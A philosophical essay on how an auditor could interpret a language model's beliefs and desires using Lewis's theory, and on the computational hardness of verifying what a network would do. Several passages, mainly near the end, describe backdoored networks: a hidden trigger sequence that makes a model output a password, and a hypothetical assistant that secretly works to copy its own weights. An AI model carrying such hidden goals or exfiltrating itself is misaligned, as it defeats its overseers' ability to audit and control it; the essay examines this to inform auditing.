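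Suppose only the prompt counts as the model's evidence. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". No inductive method that people use would lead from the question alone to that answer, so the auditor would have to say that the model believed Canberra was the capital before it had any evidence.

If training text counts as evidence, the belief is easy to explain, because thousands of training documents give Canberra as the capital. But training a network on a document differs a lot from a person reading it. A careful reader who saw the same rumour ten thousand times might notice that the websites were copying each other. Training adjusts the network to predict each copy, whether or not the rumour is true. Text is also primarily evidence about what people write. Fairy tales, for example, provide plenty of evidence that people write about dragons but very little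 that dragons exist.

Lewis's simplified model from 1983 suggests how to count both. As *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains it, the interpreter assigns the subject an initial probability distribution P and a utility function U. P captures how the subject is disposed to form beliefs in response to evidence, and U captures its basic values. After the subject receives evidence e, its beliefs are P(· | e), the initial probabilities updated on e. P and U fit the subject only if, for any evidence e it might receive, it would then do what has the highest expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

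A language model's weights could determine P, and its prompt could supply e. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that supports this division. A model often does better at naming Marie Curie's nationality when the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's, although its weights have not changed. Xie and colleagues compared such learning in GPT-2 with that of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which revises probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, and found that GPT-2 learned quickly in a similar way.

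The auditor can test this kind of fit without deciding whether the training text was evidence. She does have to decide this if several choices of P and U fit equally well, because Lewis then prefers attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. Near-certainty about Canberra is reasonable only if the training text is part of that life. The best policy is probably to count both the training text and the prompt as evidence, using the training text to judge the model's initial beliefs and the prompt to judge how it revises them.

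For instance, a model whose training text ends before an election may name the previous president when asked who is president. An auditor who knows when the text ends can treat this as an understandable error. If the prompt contains a reliable report of the election and the model still names the previous president, she must suppose that it distrusts the report or did not take it in.

Prompts contain instructions as well as information. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user who asks a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next seems to encounter two different sets of desires. An interpreter could count two agents, or could ascribe a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and treat the instructions as evidence about how to achieve it. The second option suits Lewis's simplified model better, since U stays fixed while the evidence changes. But Elliott reports that Lewis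 considered the fixed U one of the model's serious oversimplifications, because people's basic desires can change.

### A choice between answering and searching

A small example shows how much a model's choices can reveal about its beliefs. Suppose a model can answer a question immediately or search first, which always yields the right answer but reduces the model's utility by c. A right answer has utility 1 for the model, and a wrong one has utility −L. Let p be the model's credence, or degree of belief, that its immediate answer would be right.

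The expected utility of answering at once is p − (1 − p)L, while searching is worth 1 − c. The model should therefore answer when

p − (1 − p)L > 1 − c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/(1 + L).

The auditor knows neither p nor c, which is how much the model dislikes searching. She varies the penalty L, telling the model its value each time, and finds that the model answers whenever L is below 1 and searches whenever L is above 1. At L = 1 it must be indifferent, so p = 1 − c/2. This fits both a confident model that hardly minds searching (p = 0.9, c = 0.2) and a less confident one that minds it more (p = 0.8, c = 0.4).

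Varying L further can't distinguish between these interpretations. The first predicts that the model answers when 0.1(1 + L) < 0.2, and the second when 0.2(1 + L) < 0.4. Each condition holds exactly when L is below 1.

A choice that does not involve searching can separate them. The auditor lets the model choose between one point if its answer is right and a lottery ticket that wins one point with probability 0.85. The model gets nothing if the answer is wrong or the ticket loses. With p = 0.9 it should bet on its answer, and with p = 0.8 it should take the ticket. The auditor can narrow down p by changing the ticket's probability of winning, and then calculate c = 2(1 − p).

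This calculation assumes that the model values points as the auditor says it should. Suppose it counts each penalty double. A stated L of 1 then counts as 2, and p = 0.9 implies c = 0.3 instead of 0.2. The lottery still shows that p is 0.9, but the auditor gets c wrong. She can check for this by adding a known charge of 0.1 to every search. The model will then switch at L = 2 if it takes penalties at their stated value, or at L = 1.5 if it counts them double.

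She could then suspect that the model doesn't trust the search engine, or that it cares about something other than points. Each suspicion needs a further test, and tests alone will not exclude every strange combination of beliefs and desires. Charity helps rule out such combinations. Lewis wrote that common sense limits basic desires, so a basic craving for "a saucer of mud" would be unintelligible.

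Real choices won't switch so neatly. A model might search at L = 0.9, answer at 1.1 and search at every higher penalty. Elliott stresses that this need not be a problem for Lewis, who thought common sense expects people to be close to rational, not perfectly rational. The best interpretation can therefore leave some mistakes unexplained, so the auditor shouldn't invent a desire to excuse each one.

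### Rerunning a saved state

Each of these tests changes the person who takes it. If Karl has just refused a bet at one penalty, he may remember the refusal, want to be consistent, or wonder what the questions are for. By the tenth bet, his credence may have changed.

With a language model, the auditor can present each choice to a separate copy of one state, saved just after the model has processed the question. In each copy, she can read the probabilities of the tokens for "answer" and "search" instead of relying on which one the program picks. No copy receives information about the others' choices.

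The offers themselves can still change what the copies believe. Elliott points out that expected utility theory relates a person's choices in a situation to her attitudes in that same situation, and allows that her attitudes might have been different with other options. The theory therefore doesn't support economists' former hope of reading preferences directly from what a person would choose from different sets of options. A penalty of 100 points, for example, might suggest to the model that it faces a trick question, and lower p from 0.9 to 0.7. The copies have the same past because they start from the same saved state, but they may have different credences once they have read their offers. The auditor might tell every copy that a computer picked the penalty at random, so that its size gives no information about the question, but she would still have to assume that the copies believe her.

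Reruns are more straightforwardly useful for varying the evidence. Read literally, the 1974 principles relate Karl's beliefs to the evidence he has had and to what he does. Elliott argues that Lewis's considered view also includes what Karl would do after other evidence. Someone afraid of clowns, for example, is disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if they never meet a clown. An interpreter of Karl has to infer this disposition, whereas an auditor can test for a model's dispositions by running a copy on evidence the original never received.

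New evidence can also help the auditor choose between the two interpretations in the example. Suppose a copy reads a note that it considers twice as likely to exist if its answer is right as if it is wrong. Its odds that the answer is right should then double. If p was 0.9, the odds go from 9:1 to 18:1, and the copy should switch to searching at L = 2.8. If p was 0.8, they go from 4:1 to 8:1, and it should switch at L = 2.6. The difference is small, and the auditor has to know how much weight the copy gives the note. But the example illustrates Elliott's point that an interpretation of one state constrains the interpretation of all the states that could have come before or after it.

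### Block's lookup table

All these tests use the weights only to run the model. Charity draws on the subject's evidence, Rationalization on its behaviour, and Manifestation on its dispositions to speak. The other principles relate attitudes and meanings to each other. None of the principles refers to how the subject works inside, so the weights matter mainly because they ground the model's dispositions. If a company let an outside auditor save and rerun the model's states without showing her the weights, she could apply the 1974 principles just as well.

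In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes it look like a mistake to ascribe beliefs from evidence and dispositions alone. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It behaves like an intelligent speaker for the whole hour, but it only looks up its replies. Most people intuitively judge that it understands nothing. Yet an interpreter who considered only its evidence and dispositions would ascribe the same beliefs to it as to a person who would give the same replies.

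Lewis did not want to define belief by dispositions alone. According to Elliott, he later called the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic" and explained that it had begun as a conversation with Davidson in which he granted too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes how he had combined identity theory with functionalism. He identified mental states with physical states, and picked out which physical states these are by their typical causes and effects.

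Lewis set out this approach in 1972 and again in *Reduction of Mind*. Common sense associates each mental state with a causal role, meaning the state's typical causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state typically occupies the role of pain. Because the roles mention other mental states, Lewis defined all the states together. If common sense recognized only three mental states, it would describe one complex role for all three, and the second state would be whatever comes second in a trio of states that occupies that role. On this account, Karl's beliefs are inner states that cause his behaviour, not just patterns in it.

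Whether this excludes Block's machine depends on how finely common sense divides the mind. At any moment, the machine is at one place in its list, which depends on what people have typed and determines the machine's next line. Further typing moves it to a new place. Elliott reports that Lewis preferred to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state, because common sense gives little guidance on how to divide that system into parts. The machine's place in the list could fill much of the role of such a state.

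A better reason to exclude Block's machine is that a single place in its list would have to be an experience, a belief and an intention all at once. Lewis's account places experiences between the surroundings and the beliefs, and intentions between the beliefs and the behaviour. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Lewis allowed a state to deserve its name when it occupies the role imperfectly, but it does make inner structure relevant to whether a system has beliefs.

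No real language model is a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and even a tiny fraction would be too many to list in 70 billion weights. But a network can memorize some answers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first it got all its training examples right and did badly on new ones, like a table with missing rows. After much more training, it learned a general method and did well on both. New questions were therefore enough to distinguish memorization from the general method. Only a table with no missing rows would have the same dispositions as a system that works out its answers, and the auditor would have to look inside to tell those two apart.

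### Common sense and machines trained on human text

Lewis endorsed his principles only for human beings, though in *Reduction of Mind* he thought common-sense psychology might also apply to space aliens. It may seem to apply more easily to a language model, since training has made the model's outputs resemble human writing, which generally reflects the writer's beliefs and desires.

That resemblance can also be a reason for suspicion. A character in a novel acts on beliefs and desires because the novelist knows how people behave, so the character's fit with the theory is no evidence that the character has a mind. A network that continues human text might likewise produce speech that fits the theory whether or not it has any attitudes.

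Lewis's definition gives a partial answer. He would ask whether the network's states and dispositions conform to the theory, not why they do. People conform to it partly because of evolution and upbringing, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs. But the network has to conform in what it would do given other evidence and options, not only in a few plausible paragraphs.

Interpretationism, a related view, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), judge such explanations by their accuracy, the range of circumstances they cover, and how easily people can derive predictions from them. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then write that Lu does research, holds office hours and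 reads French. This is easy to predict if one supposes that the model believes what the user told it. An explanation based on the weights and the training data would be correct but far harder to predict from.

Lederman and Mahowald deny beliefs to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than ascribing beliefs to it does. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine. Its table would predict every reply but would be too large for anyone to use, while a few ascribed beliefs would predict many replies quickly. Interpretationists might therefore have to accept that Block's machine has beliefs, though Lewis's causal account gives some reason to resist this.

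Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. If a model backs its answer at odds of 0.85 when the prompt uses "bet" but takes the lottery ticket when the prompt uses "wager", no single credence fits both choices. Lewis could ignore isolated failures of this kind, as he could human slips. If they were pervasive, nothing would come close to occupying the role of belief, and the word "belief" would not apply. Lewis thought the boundary between these cases is vague. He compared borderline cases to "dephlogisticated air", a name from an abandoned theory of combustion, and supposed there is no fact about whether it refers to oxygen or to nothing.

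### When speech is trained

The principles about language assume that people's speech normally depends on their beliefs. But developers can train a model's speech directly. If they reward it for outputting "I'm not sure" or "I have no opinions", its disposition to say these sentences need not come from believing them. Manifestation makes an exception for speakers with a reason to deceive, but a model trained this way may have no such reason.

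Lewis's principle of truthfulness is also hard to apply. A network trained only to predict text will continue a fairy tale with falsehoods as readily as an encyclopedia with truths, so it doesn't seem to have a desire to say only what is true. Further training can make an assistant more truthful, and users may come to expect it to be truthful. But Lewis's convention also requires the assistant to have expectations about the users, and the auditor would have to establish those separately.

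The auditor may not need Truthfulness to find out what the model's sentences mean. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a machine without attitudes can produce meaningful text, just as a photocopier can. A printed copy of the name "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because of how it was copied from something a person wrote. They argue that a machine's new sentences can also have meaning if the machine responds in the right way to features of its training text, such as whether people could understand that text. If they are right, the auditor can obtain much of M from the English of the people who wrote the training data before she knows anything about Ao, which reverses the order Lewis favoured.

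Lederman and Mahowald also describe cases that are hard to explain this way. A language model can introduce a new name for something, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and no earlier use of the name connects it to him. Theories of reference usually explain a new name by the speaker's intention to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald think such cases are some evidence that language models have intentions, though they have some sympathy for the reply that the new names do not refer to anything.

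Knowing what a sentence means does not show whether the speaker believes it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French aloud phonetically without understanding it. Her sentences might be meaningful, and she certainly has beliefs, but she isn't expressing them.

The favoured method allows for this because it treats speech as one kind of behaviour among others. Suppose the model in the earlier example says it is 60 percent sure of its answer, and switches from answering to searching at L = 1. If the report is accurate, then p = 0.6 and c = 0.8, so the model greatly dislikes searching. The auditor could also ascribe p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, together with a trained tendency to sound modest. The lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.85 distinguishes these interpretations, since a model with p = 0.6 will take the ticket and one with p = 0.9 will bet on its answer despite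 what it said.

A company could also train the model on bets. If it trained the model to take the ticket only in bets worded like the auditor's, the model's other choices might still fit p = 0.9, and she could look for them. But if the training made the model do everything, including betting, searching, planning and revising its views, exactly as a system with a credence of 0.6 would, then its credence would be 0.6 by the 1974 principles. Lewis's later account would also require an inner state that causes all this behaviour in the way a belief does. If the model had such a state, there would be no hidden credence of 0.9 for the auditor to find.

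## Computing what a network would do in every circumstance

Interpreting a subject by Lewis's principles depends heavily on what the subject would do in circumstances that may never arise. Lewis gives his interpreter these facts in advance, as part of P. An auditor with a network's weights has to work them out by running the network or by proving something about it.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, gives an example of a belief that an interpreter might miss without counterfactual facts. Someone walking alone through a forest glimpses a motionless rabbit in the grass. He gives no sign of having seen it and forgets it before the end of the walk. For a moment he believed that there was a rabbit ahead, and he would have said so if he had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards. Someone who knows only what the walker actually did, or even what actually happened in his brain, may not be able to tell that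 he had this belief. Byrne concludes that an interpreter has to know what the subject would have done. He adds that nobody interpreting people in ordinary life has nearly that much counterfactual knowledge.

The auditor of a language model can arrange the meeting by adding a hunter's question to a saved state. This takes almost no effort, but it shows her only how the model responds to one question from one hunter.

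### One prompt and every prompt

In a forward pass, a network with 70 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or about 140 billion operations. Suitable chips do this in a fraction of a second. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

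The auditor can sometimes establish a claim about all prompts by reading the weights, without running any prompts. Suppose a unit receives only activations that are zero or positive, all its weights are negative, and its constant is zero. Its weighted sum can never be above zero, so if its function f replaces negative numbers with zero, the unit's activation is zero on every prompt. Someone limited to the network's inputs and outputs could never be sure of this.

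A huge number of cases is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, at most one per hole. A person sees immediately that this is impossible. Large classes of algorithms, given the same problem as a logical formula, need an exponential number of steps to establish it because they keep trying arrangements. Complexity theory gives reason to think that networks do not always allow an auditor a shortcut like the person's.

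### A door with three switches

A very small network shows where the difficulty comes from. It controls a door with three switches, A, B and C, each of which is 1 when up and 0 when down. The door should open only if

- A or B is up,
- C is up whenever A is up, and
- B and C are not both up.

Let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Three units in the middle of the network check the conditions, and a fourth combines the results:

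h₁ = ReLU(1 − A − B)

h₂ = ReLU(A − C)

h₃ = ReLU(B + C − 1)

output = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃)

Each of the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ is 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds. The output is 1, and the door opens, only if all three conditions hold. If A is up, C must be up too, so B must be down. If A is down, B must be up, so C must be down. Two of the eight settings therefore open the door.

Asking whether this network ever outputs 1 is the same as asking whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions, which logicians call the satisfiability problem. Suppose the door has 300 switches and a thousand conditions. The network's weights still fit in a small file, and its owner knows exactly what each one is for. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and she may not know whether any of them opens the door.

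Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as n², from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. As Aaronson explains, the class P contains, roughly, the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution takes far longer. Satisfiability belongs to NP because anyone given a proposed setting of the 300 switches can try it and see whether the door opens.

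Satisfiability is also NP-complete, as is Sudoku on boards of any size, which means that a fast method for either would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Fast algorithms do exist for satisfiability when each condition offers only two alternatives, as in the example, but nobody has found one for conditions with three.

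### What is hard to establish about a network

Real networks accept inputs other than 0 and 1, which makes the link with satisfiability less direct. If all three switches were halfway up, at 0.5, then h₁, h₂ and h₃ would all be zero and the door would open. Halfway settings might also open a door whose conditions contradict each other. A proof that questions about networks are as hard as satisfiability has to exclude such inputs.

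Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired earlier proofs that had gaps of this kind. They study whether at least one input that satisfies a given set of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another set. One component in their construction computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε. If ε is 0.1 and x is in the range from 0 to 1, the result is 0.1 when x is 0 or 1 and smaller everywhere else. Requiring a result of 0.1 therefore excludes switches that are partly up.

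The problem has been proved NP-complete. It belongs to NP because each ReLU unit is either active, passing on its sum unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once someone guesses which units are active, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input for that pattern or show that none exists. The problem is hard because n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. It becomes easy if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

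Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and constants can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. They report that all known algorithms for the problem scale poorly to large networks.

One prompt is enough to prove that a network can be made to output a password, and anyone can run that prompt to check. If no prompt works, there may be no short proof of that. This is a problem for auditors looking for a dangerous behaviour, because they hope to find that no prompt produces it.

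Other questions about dispositions are at least as difficult. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a network to accept or reject papers. The author of a rejected paper might ask for the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. She might also ask which features of the paper guaranteed its rejection whatever the others were, or what share of papers with certain features the network accepts. For networks of ReLU units with yes-or-no inputs, Barceló and colleagues prove that

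- deciding whether changing at most k features would reverse the verdict is NP-complete,
- finding out whether k features are enough to guarantee the verdict is harder still, as far as anyone knows, because it asks whether there is some set of features that works for every combination of the others, and
- counting the accepted inputs is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

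The count is just as hard to compute for a single unit with no hidden layer, even though it has only a few weights. For a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, fast algorithms can find both the smallest change and the count.

An interpreter would ask questions like these. To find out how firmly a model holds a belief, the auditor may want to know the smallest addition to the prompt that would change its answer. A fast method that always found the smallest such addition for ReLU networks would show that P equals NP.

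But the results concern methods that must work on every network. They do not imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyse, since it may contain regularities that make many questions about it easy to answer. They also describe how the computation required grows with the size of the network, while an auditor has one network of a fixed size. Aaronson discusses the same objection for chess. Computing perfect play on an n × n board takes exponential time as n grows, but on an ordinary board it takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, which technically counts as polynomial. He replies that results about growth are usually a good guide to cases of realistic size, though why this is so is itself a philosophical question.

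People can also make networks hard to analyse on purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the person who trains certain kinds of network can hide a behaviour in them so that no efficient inspection will find it. Finding the circuits that produce a behaviour might provide shortcuts for computing what a network would do, but many forms of that search are themselves intractable.

### Programs that may never stop

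A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, so a computer with enough time could answer any question about prompts of up to 100 tokens and outputs of limited length. This may not hold if the network is part of a program that can keep writing, calling tools and saving notes without limit.

The halting problem then applies. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run for ever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such H can exist.

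Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing a password at some point. Suppose a procedure could tell for every program whether it ever prints a password. Given any program p that prints no password, someone could write a new program that runs p and then prints one. The new program prints a password exactly when p stops, so the procedure would also reveal whether p stops, which is impossible in general.

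Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, apply the theorem to neuroscience. They suppose a scientist has a circuit's complete "source code", meaning its wiring and the function each node computes. To count as having reverse engineered the circuit, she must produce a compact program that finds the smallest set of interventions needed to give the circuit a desired behaviour. The program has to be compact so that she can't store a simulation of everything. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can meet this requirement for every circuit in their model, though they show it is possible for some simple ones, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

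Chalmers concedes that the halting problem may limit interpretation if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether it halts. Suppose an assistant is told to look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to email its user when it finds one. Whether it would ever send the email depends on whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. But the auditor can ascribe the goal of finding such a number to the assistant without knowing whether there is one. Interpreters of people seldom need to know how an endless search would turn out, so this limit may matter less than it first appears.

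Strictly speaking, the limit does not apply to physical computers either. A machine with a fixed amount of memory, no randomness and no further input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer could wait to see which happens, but a machine with a million bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible states, so the wait could be far too long to be practical. Aaronson describes a similar observation about mathematics that the logician Kurt Gödel made in a 1956 letter. No procedure can decide whether any given statement has a proof, but a computer could find out whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings. For n = 1,000, the search would outlast the universe. For real systems, the main question is therefore how long an answer would take.

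### Searching for an interpretation

Even if the auditor knew everything the network would do, she would still have to find beliefs and desires that fit. Lewis's interpreter is willing to try every possible solution. Suppose Karl has attitudes towards only five propositions. Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways the world might be. If the interpreter distinguishes ten levels of credence and ten levels of desire for each of these 32 ways, she has 10³² × 10³² = 10⁶⁴ candidates. Testing a billion billion candidates per second would take her about 3 × 10³⁸ years. With a sixth proposition, the number of candidates rises to 10¹²⁸.

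A more sensible method does much better. Credences must add up to 1, and if each is a multiple of one tenth there are only about 1.1 billion ways to spread them over 32 possibilities. Suppose the interpreter picks one of these and assumes that it also fixes Karl's credences given each action. If Karl did a when he could have done b, the desires she ascribes must satisfy

Σ [P(w | a) − P(w | b)] · U(w) ≥ 0.

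The values U(w) are the only unknowns, and they appear only multiplied by known numbers. Linear programming can therefore quickly find desires that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none do. The interpreter must also require that Karl prefer some things to others, since someone indifferent to everything would satisfy every inequality. If each set of credences takes a thousandth of a second, she could finish in about 13 days.

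This works only because the example is small. Twenty propositions give more than a million possibilities, and more than 10⁵³ ways to divide credence among them in tenths. Interpreters also face constraints that are sets of alternatives rather than neat inequalities. If Karl carries an umbrella, he may expect rain, want to look respectable, or intend to lend it to someone. If he leaves his window open, he may not expect rain, may want fresh air, or may not care about the carpet. Finding attitudes that satisfy at least one alternative for every observation is the problem of the door with many switches, which is NP-complete in its general form.

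People nevertheless interpret each other quickly, perhaps because they consider only a few likely explanations and accept a rough fit, or because ordinary behaviour rarely produces the hardest cases. An auditor of a network can use the same strategies, but she has less reason to trust her sense of which explanations are likely.

Checking a candidate set of attitudes is also difficult, because the auditor must confirm that in every situation the subject does what someone with those attitudes should do. The question of which features of a paper guarantee its rejection has the same form, since those features must lead to rejection whatever the paper's other features are. Lewis's interpreter avoids this difficulty too, because P already contains the subject's response to each situation.

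### What random trials can establish

An auditor who can't cover every prompt can test some at random. Suppose she draws 30,000 prompts from the records of ordinary use, and the network never outputs a password. If it did so on a proportion ε of such prompts, the probability of seeing no case in m independent trials would be

(1 − ε)ᵐ.

For ε = 1/10,000 and m = 30,000, this is just under 0.05. So if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, more than 95 percent of such tests would turn up at least one case. The auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In general, m trials without a case let her exclude rates above roughly 3/m. To exclude a rate of one in a billion, she would need three billion trials.

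A low rate may not be reassuring. If people have a million conversations a day with the model, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 still allows almost a hundred passwords a day.

The result also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. Suppose the network outputs the password whenever a prompt starts with one particular sequence of ten tokens. A prompt of random tokens starts with that sequence once in 10⁵⁰ times, and the records of ordinary use may not contain it. The auditor's estimate of the rate in ordinary use would be correct, but anyone who knew the sequence could get the password at any time.

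Access to the network's internals makes sampling more informative, because the auditor can read each token's probability. If the password were a single token with a probability of one in ten million after every sampled prompt, she would almost certainly never see it in 30,000 ordinary trials, but she could read its probability on the first. She can also sample rare situations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If one prompt in a million mentions a certain bank, and the network outputs a password in a fifth of those, they add one in five million to the overall rate. However, she has to suspect the bank before she can target those prompts. Gradients may help her find prompts that make the output more likely, but a failed search does not prove that no such prompts exist.

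Random trials can also test an interpretation as a whole. Aaronson describes a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about someone who has to choose between a finite number |H| of hypotheses, one of which is right. To be confident that every hypothesis that fits all the trials will also be correct in at least a proportion 1 − ε of future cases, with a probability of at most δ that this fails, she needs

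m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

trials. The proof uses the formula above. A bad hypothesis survives m trials with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, and there are at most |H| bad hypotheses.

Suppose each of the 10⁶⁴ interpretations of Karl predicts which of two options he will take in any situation. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 15,000 random situations are enough, because the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Someone with access to a network could easily run 15,000 trials, but she would still have to find an interpretation that fits them among the 10⁶⁴. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right and that future situations are drawn from the same distribution as the ones she tested. The trials can't distinguish between two interpretations that always make the same predictions.

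### Having the weights and knowing what follows from them

The weights and the code together imply how the network would respond to every prompt, so anyone who has both may seem to know all these responses already, or at least to have the knowledge and need only look at it. Formal theories of knowledge face the same problem, known as logical omniscience. In the usual theory, someone knows a proposition if it is true in every possible world compatible with her information. Anything that follows logically from what she knows is also true in all those worlds, so she knows that too. The theory therefore implies that anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

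*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares several ways to avoid this result. The simplest represents a person's knowledge as a list of sentences that need not include everything that follows from them. Another, algorithmic knowledge, gives her a procedure for answering questions and counts her as knowing a sentence if the procedure returns "Yes" for it.

Aaronson thinks such a procedure should also be fast enough. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also picks out exactly one prime, yet nobody would have said that mathematicians knew a larger prime. Aaronson suggests the difference lies in the available algorithms. A computer can write out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in time proportional to how many there are, but no known method is guaranteed to find the next prime with similar efficiency.

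The distinction between describing something and being able to find it also applies to a file of weights. "The network's most probable next token after this prompt" and "the first prompt in alphabetical order that makes the network output a password" may each describe exactly one thing. The auditor can compute the token with one forward pass, but she might search for the prompt for longer than the age of the universe. It would be odd to say that she knows the prompt, just as it would be to say that mathematicians knew the next prime before they found it.

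In another example that Aaronson takes from Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but have trouble finding the prime factors of 1591, although both questions concern the same fact. Aaronson explains this by treating knowledge as the ability to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People know a fast way to multiply but not to factor. Similarly, the auditor has a fast way to get from a prompt to an output, but may have none to get from an output to a prompt. A printed telephone directory is a simpler example, since people can look up a number by name much faster than a name by number.

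Aaronson acknowledges that one question can belong to several families. Asking whether 432,150 is composite is an instance of asking whether a large number is composite, which people generally find hard. It is also an instance of asking whether a number ending in 0 is composite, which anyone who notices the last digit can answer at once. Likewise, whether a unit is ever active can be hard to establish in general but obvious to an auditor who notices that all its weights are negative. What she knows therefore depends partly on which patterns she recognizes, and two people with the same file may recognize different ones. Aaronson does not claim that complexity theory has solved the problem of logical omniscience, but his account gives a plausible answer about the weights. Someone who has the file and can run it can find out how the network would respond to any prompt she chooses, but she does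 not yet know what it would do in every circumstance.

### Whether the interpreter's limits affect what is believed

For Lewis, if the physical facts and the principles together settle that Karl believes something, then he believes it, even if working this out would take longer than the age of the universe.

Other philosophers connect belief more closely with interpreters than Lewis does. Byrne attributes to Davidson and Dennett a view he calls interpretivism, which holds that we can know a priori, without observation, that someone believes p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief. Byrne says that Lewis is "certainly not an interpretivist". The ideal interpreter is an idealized human being, so it matters how far she is idealized. Byrne's version of Dennett's interpreter has unlimited concentration and never misapplies the ordinary methods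 of interpretation, but she uses the same methods as everyone else.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports Kathrin Glüer's reading of Davidson, on which the evidence for what people mean must be available to an ordinary interpreter who is not omniscient. People communicate what they mean, so others must be able to know it. The paper argues against any such limit on evidence. Bees can see ultraviolet light and people can't, but it would be wrong to refuse to ascribe perceptions of ultraviolet colours to bees for that reason, because an interpreter can rely on optics. Once she is allowed to use theory, there seems to be no principled way to limit her evidence.

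This argument concerns what evidence an interpreter may use, not how much computation she may do. Someone could accept it and still hold that a subject has only the beliefs that an interpreter could work out from all the evidence with a feasible amount of computation. Aaronson's distinction between polynomial and exponential time might supply a principled limit, since it does not depend on how fast current computers are. But the distinction applies to families of problems whose size can grow without bound, and Karl has a fixed size. Any limit for him would have to be a number of steps, and it is hard to see why he should have a belief that takes 10³⁰ steps to discover but lack one that takes 10³¹.

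Feasibility matters differently in Dennett's view, which ties belief to efficient prediction. According to Byrne, Dennett points out that nobody can in practice predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, because the machine is too complicated. An interpreter with unlimited powers could predict them from the physics alone, so she would not need to ascribe beliefs.

Suppose a network behaves like a helpful assistant unless a prompt starts with a secret sequence of ten tokens, after which it works to copy its own weights to another computer. People who don't know the sequence can predict the network's behaviour very well by ascribing to it the goals of a helpful assistant. The person who planted the sequence could predict more by also ascribing the goal of copying its weights. If goals depended on what a particular interpreter could feasibly predict, the network would have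 this further goal relative only to that person. It would also acquire the goal relative to an auditor on the day she found the sequence, although nothing in the network had changed. Robert Williams, whose work the paper on the interpreter's role discusses, considers it bizarre to make the truth about one person's beliefs depend on another's projects and beliefs.

Lewis's position has neither consequence. The network's disposition to respond to the sequence is part of P from the start, and an interpretation that leaves it out fits the facts less well, whether or not anyone can find this out. This seems the better view of the network's goals, but it means that someone can have every weight, apply the right principles, test the network for years, and still be wrong about those goals.

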